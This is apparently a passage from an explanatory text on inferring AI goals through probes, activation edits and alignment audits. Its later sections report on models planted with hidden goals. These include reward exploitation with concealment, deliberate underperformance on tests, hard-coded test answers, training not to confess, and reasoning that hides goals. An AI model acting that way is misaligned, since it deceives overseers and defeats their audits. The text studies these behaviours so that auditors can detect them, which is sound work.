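*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that di Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, a case of goal misgeneralization like the one in CoinRun.

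Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the two. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model using three distances in the maze was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict the choice even after accounting for the walking distance. The network's goal therefore depended partly on the maze, and a single reward for cheese would describe it badly.

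About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations corresponding to the maze. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of them tracked the cheese. They then ran the network on one maze while replacing the activations in those 11 channels with those from a second maze. The most likely move at the decision point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% shows that the channels also carry a little information besides the cheese's location.

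Setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze. Mini and colleagues calculated the typical per-step probability of taking the direct path to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every step had those probabilities, the network would complete a ten-step direct path 1.3% and 2.6% of the time, respectively. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

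These edits show that the channels help to steer the network. They add less to what we know about its goals, because activating a channel at some square is much like putting cheese there, and behaviour had already shown that the network often goes to cheese. The search also found a mechanism for only one of the two goals, so someone who had looked at these channels without watching the network run might have missed the corner goal.

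### Plans in a puzzle-playing network

Internal evidence is more useful when the question is how a system chooses its actions. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The network plays as if it plans ahead, but it has no built-in model of the game, and many learned rules of thumb might together produce the same play.

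Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The main probes had 160 weights and used only the 32 activations for that square. They did far better than probes that used the board itself.

Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to extend these routes from both ends at once, and sometimes replaced one that wouldn't work. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, the routes became better predictions of what it did afterwards.

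They then tried to change the plans by editing the network's activations. They designed levels with a short and a long way to do the same thing, and marked the short way as unused and the start of the long way as used. The table shows how often the network solved the level the long way after these edits and after random edits of similar size.

| Layer edited | Longer walk | Longer walk, random edit | Longer push | Longer push, random edit |
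|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits based on the probes worked much more often than the random edits, although the random edits did better than one might expect and their success varied widely from one edit to another. Together with the changing routes, this is good evidence that the network plans, but it doesn't fully identify the goal. A network whose goal was to put boxes on targets would make the same plans as one whose only goal was to finish the level, because finishing requires putting the boxes on the targets.

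### A language model that finds its way

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines behavioural tests with probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model saw a grid drawn in text and had to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like.

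The model chose fewer optimal moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Reflecting, rotating or transposing the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. A habit of moving in a particular direction, like the clockwork mouse's, would probably have shown up in these tests.

The researchers also added a key to some grids. When the key opened a door that blocked the way, the model fetched it and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who checked only whether the model reached the goal would miss its tendency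 to pick up keys.

The probes used activations from just before the model began its written reasoning. They classified each square as the model's current position, the goal, a wall or empty. A small neural network probe classified about 70% of squares correctly. On 11-by-11 grids its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. Its predicted locations for the goal and the model were only approximate, but they were less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

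The researchers then compared the model's moves with these decoded maps. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map, and about 87% were optimal on the real grid. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That conclusion needs caution because a mistaken move will sometimes fit a decoded map by chance if the map has the goal in the wrong place. Many moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid, from 87% of them on the smallest grids to 61% on the largest. In those cases the model probably had better information than the probe could recover. The fit improved when the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the goal and the player, but extra candidates also make it easier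 for any move to fit.

Another set of probes were trained to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. The best of them predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before the written reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activations after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. From activations before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Guessing that the model would keep going in a straight line would probably do better than random guessing, though.

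To test whether the decoded information drove the moves, the researchers replaced activations with those from a grid where the goal or the player was somewhere else, so that a different move was best. Replacing them in one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 attempts. Replacing them in every layer did change it when done where the model read the grid or just before it answered, but the first of these is much like showing the model the other grid. The researchers think the information is spread over many layers, so the unedited layers may have made up for the edited one. However, nobody has yet shown that the model uses the information the probe decodes.

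### Classifying networks as goal-directed

The probes so far looked for particular things, such as the position of a goal. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to recognise goal-directedness in general. They compare two ways of producing a policy, such as picking one at random and finding a nearly optimal one for a random reward function. A policy's goal-directedness is then

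G = P(policy | optimised for a reward) / P(policy | picked at random).

A classifier can estimate G from examples. If both kinds of policy are equally common and the classifier gives a policy an 80% chance of being optimised, then G = 0.8/0.2 = 4. In simulated worlds with ten situations and four actions, the most useful clue was that optimised policies less often chose actions that left them where they were.

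Xu and Rivera then adapted the idea to Meta's LLaMA-2-7B. They trained some copies on maths problems using every token in each text, and others using only one random token. They treat the second kind as more goal-directed, because an agent with rare rewards has to think further ahead. They trained a classifier to distinguish the copies by their activations, and it ranked new copies, trained on different problems, in the expected order.

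This is weak evidence that the classifier detects goals. A model trained to predict one random token per text doesn't obviously have to plan further ahead than one trained to predict every token. But it gets much less feedback from each text, so the classifier may instead be detecting how much the training changed the model.

Rajcic and Søgaard object to the whole approach. Different systems can pursue the same goal through very different internal mechanisms, and a single system may use several, so a classifier trained on some of these mechanisms may not recognise the others. The goal may also lie partly outside the system. A mouse searching for something yellow may in fact be searching for cheese, and nothing in its head would distinguish the two. They also cite work by El-Gaby and colleagues on mice whose brain cells track progress through a task, which suggests that an animal can reach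 a goal without explicitly representing it.

Rajcic and Søgaard support the argument with an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, though they accept that the result may be due to the type of classifier. Xu and Rivera used activations, which show what a network does with an input, whereas these classifiers had only the raw weights. Weights are hard to interpret because many different sets of them can compute the same thing. The maze network is a counterexample to the broadest version of the claim, since Mini and colleagues found and edited a representation of where it was going. However, its redundant channels support the point that one network can pursue a goal by several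 means.

### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can check these methods by planting a goal in a model and asking investigators to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit its reward and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of researchers found the hidden objective. Taylor and colleagues (2025) ran a similar exercise with models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Investigators who could only exchange text with those models failed to identify them.

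Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaces the human teams that investigated Marks and colleagues' model with an AI investigator. The investigator could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools that interpret its activations. It found the hidden goal in only 13% of attempts, and it tended to fix on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many investigators raised the rate to 42%. If each attempt independently has a 13% chance of success, twenty attempts have a 94% chance of including at least one success, so part of the difficulty may be recognising the right answer among the wrong ones. The training-data search and the interpretability tools were both key to success. Anthropic had also used this model while developing the investigator, so success rates may be lower on other models.

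Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test, with 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or trying to make users emotionally attached. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows some of the results.

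| What the investigator could do besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Write the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Shift the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful conditions, a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts. Without those prompts, the same tools did no better than chat. All three conditions need more control than an ordinary chat window gives, but not access to activations.

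Tools that used activations helped with some models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted some behaviours by training on documents that described them, and others by training on example conversations. They also trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. For the models that learned from documents and had the milder training, five activation-based tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered it by three to four percentage points.

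*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) suggests one reason why looking inside a model can fail. A model that is keeping a word secret can refuse a direct question without using the word internally, so a tool that reads its internal activity may find no trace of the word at that moment. Investigators also have to interpret what a tool finds. In *AuditBench*, one model faked solutions by hard-coding the answers to test cases. A tool picked up activity related to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was close to the truth, but the investigator went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code and missed the hard-coding.

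An investigator can also be misled, because models whose activations Sheshadri and colleagues had shifted toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often an investigator would wrongly report one in a model that had none. Several of the 14 behaviours, such as becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, are also closer to habits than goals.

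At these rates, an audit that finds nothing provides limited reassurance. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and an audit that never raises a false alarm finds nothing. If the audit would find such a goal 58% of the time, the probability falls to 4.5%. On the hardest models in *AuditBench*, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, the average success rate was 22.2%, which would lower the probability only to 8%. Goals that nobody planted could be harder still to find, because Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant goals may leave unusually clear traces.

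### Written reasoning as another noisy record

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives an observer more evidence about their goals. Suppose the mouse writes down what it wants before each run, and the note is right 90% of the time. A note that reads "cheese" then multiplies the odds for cheese over water by 9. A left turn multiplies them by another 4, so even odds become 36 to 1. If notes were right only 70% of the time, the same note and turn would give 9.3 to 1. This calculation assumes that errors in the note and the turn are independent.

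Notes can also be wrong in a way that depends on the goal. A mouse that has learned that its trainer likes to read "cheese" may write it every day, even if it wants water. Its notes are worthless as evidence, but an observer who trusts them will reach odds of 59,049 to 1 for cheese after five notes. More notes make the error worse, as more recordings did when there was glare in the maze.

Training can produce this kind of silence. Before Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, many readily described their hidden behaviour when asked. Afterwards they confessed far less often but still showed the behaviour. These confessions were in ordinary replies, but penalising a model for mentioning a goal in its reasoning could have the same effect. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that written reasoning had become less reliable as evidence in its newest model.

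Rajcic and Søgaard add that people have to interpret such reasoning, which makes the results subjective. It is safer to use such reasoning as a source of hypotheses, as Google DeepMind did when Gemini's reasoning about its task suggested a testable change to the prompt.

Reasoning also affects how unpredictable a model looks. In the grid-world study, the model had usually settled on a move by the end of its reasoning, and then gave that move a probability close to 1. Entropy measured at that point would be almost zero, even if the model chose different moves when it faced the same grid again. The researchers therefore counted how often it made each move over repeated runs. The randomness was mostly in the reasoning, so an observer who reads the reasoning can predict the next move much better than one who sees only the grid.

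A model's written reasoning may favour the move it makes without causing it. An experimenter can test this as they would with an activation, by editing the text to favour another move and letting the model continue. If the move doesn't change, something other than the text is determining it. If it does change, the text matters, but it may still leave out other factors that influence the move.
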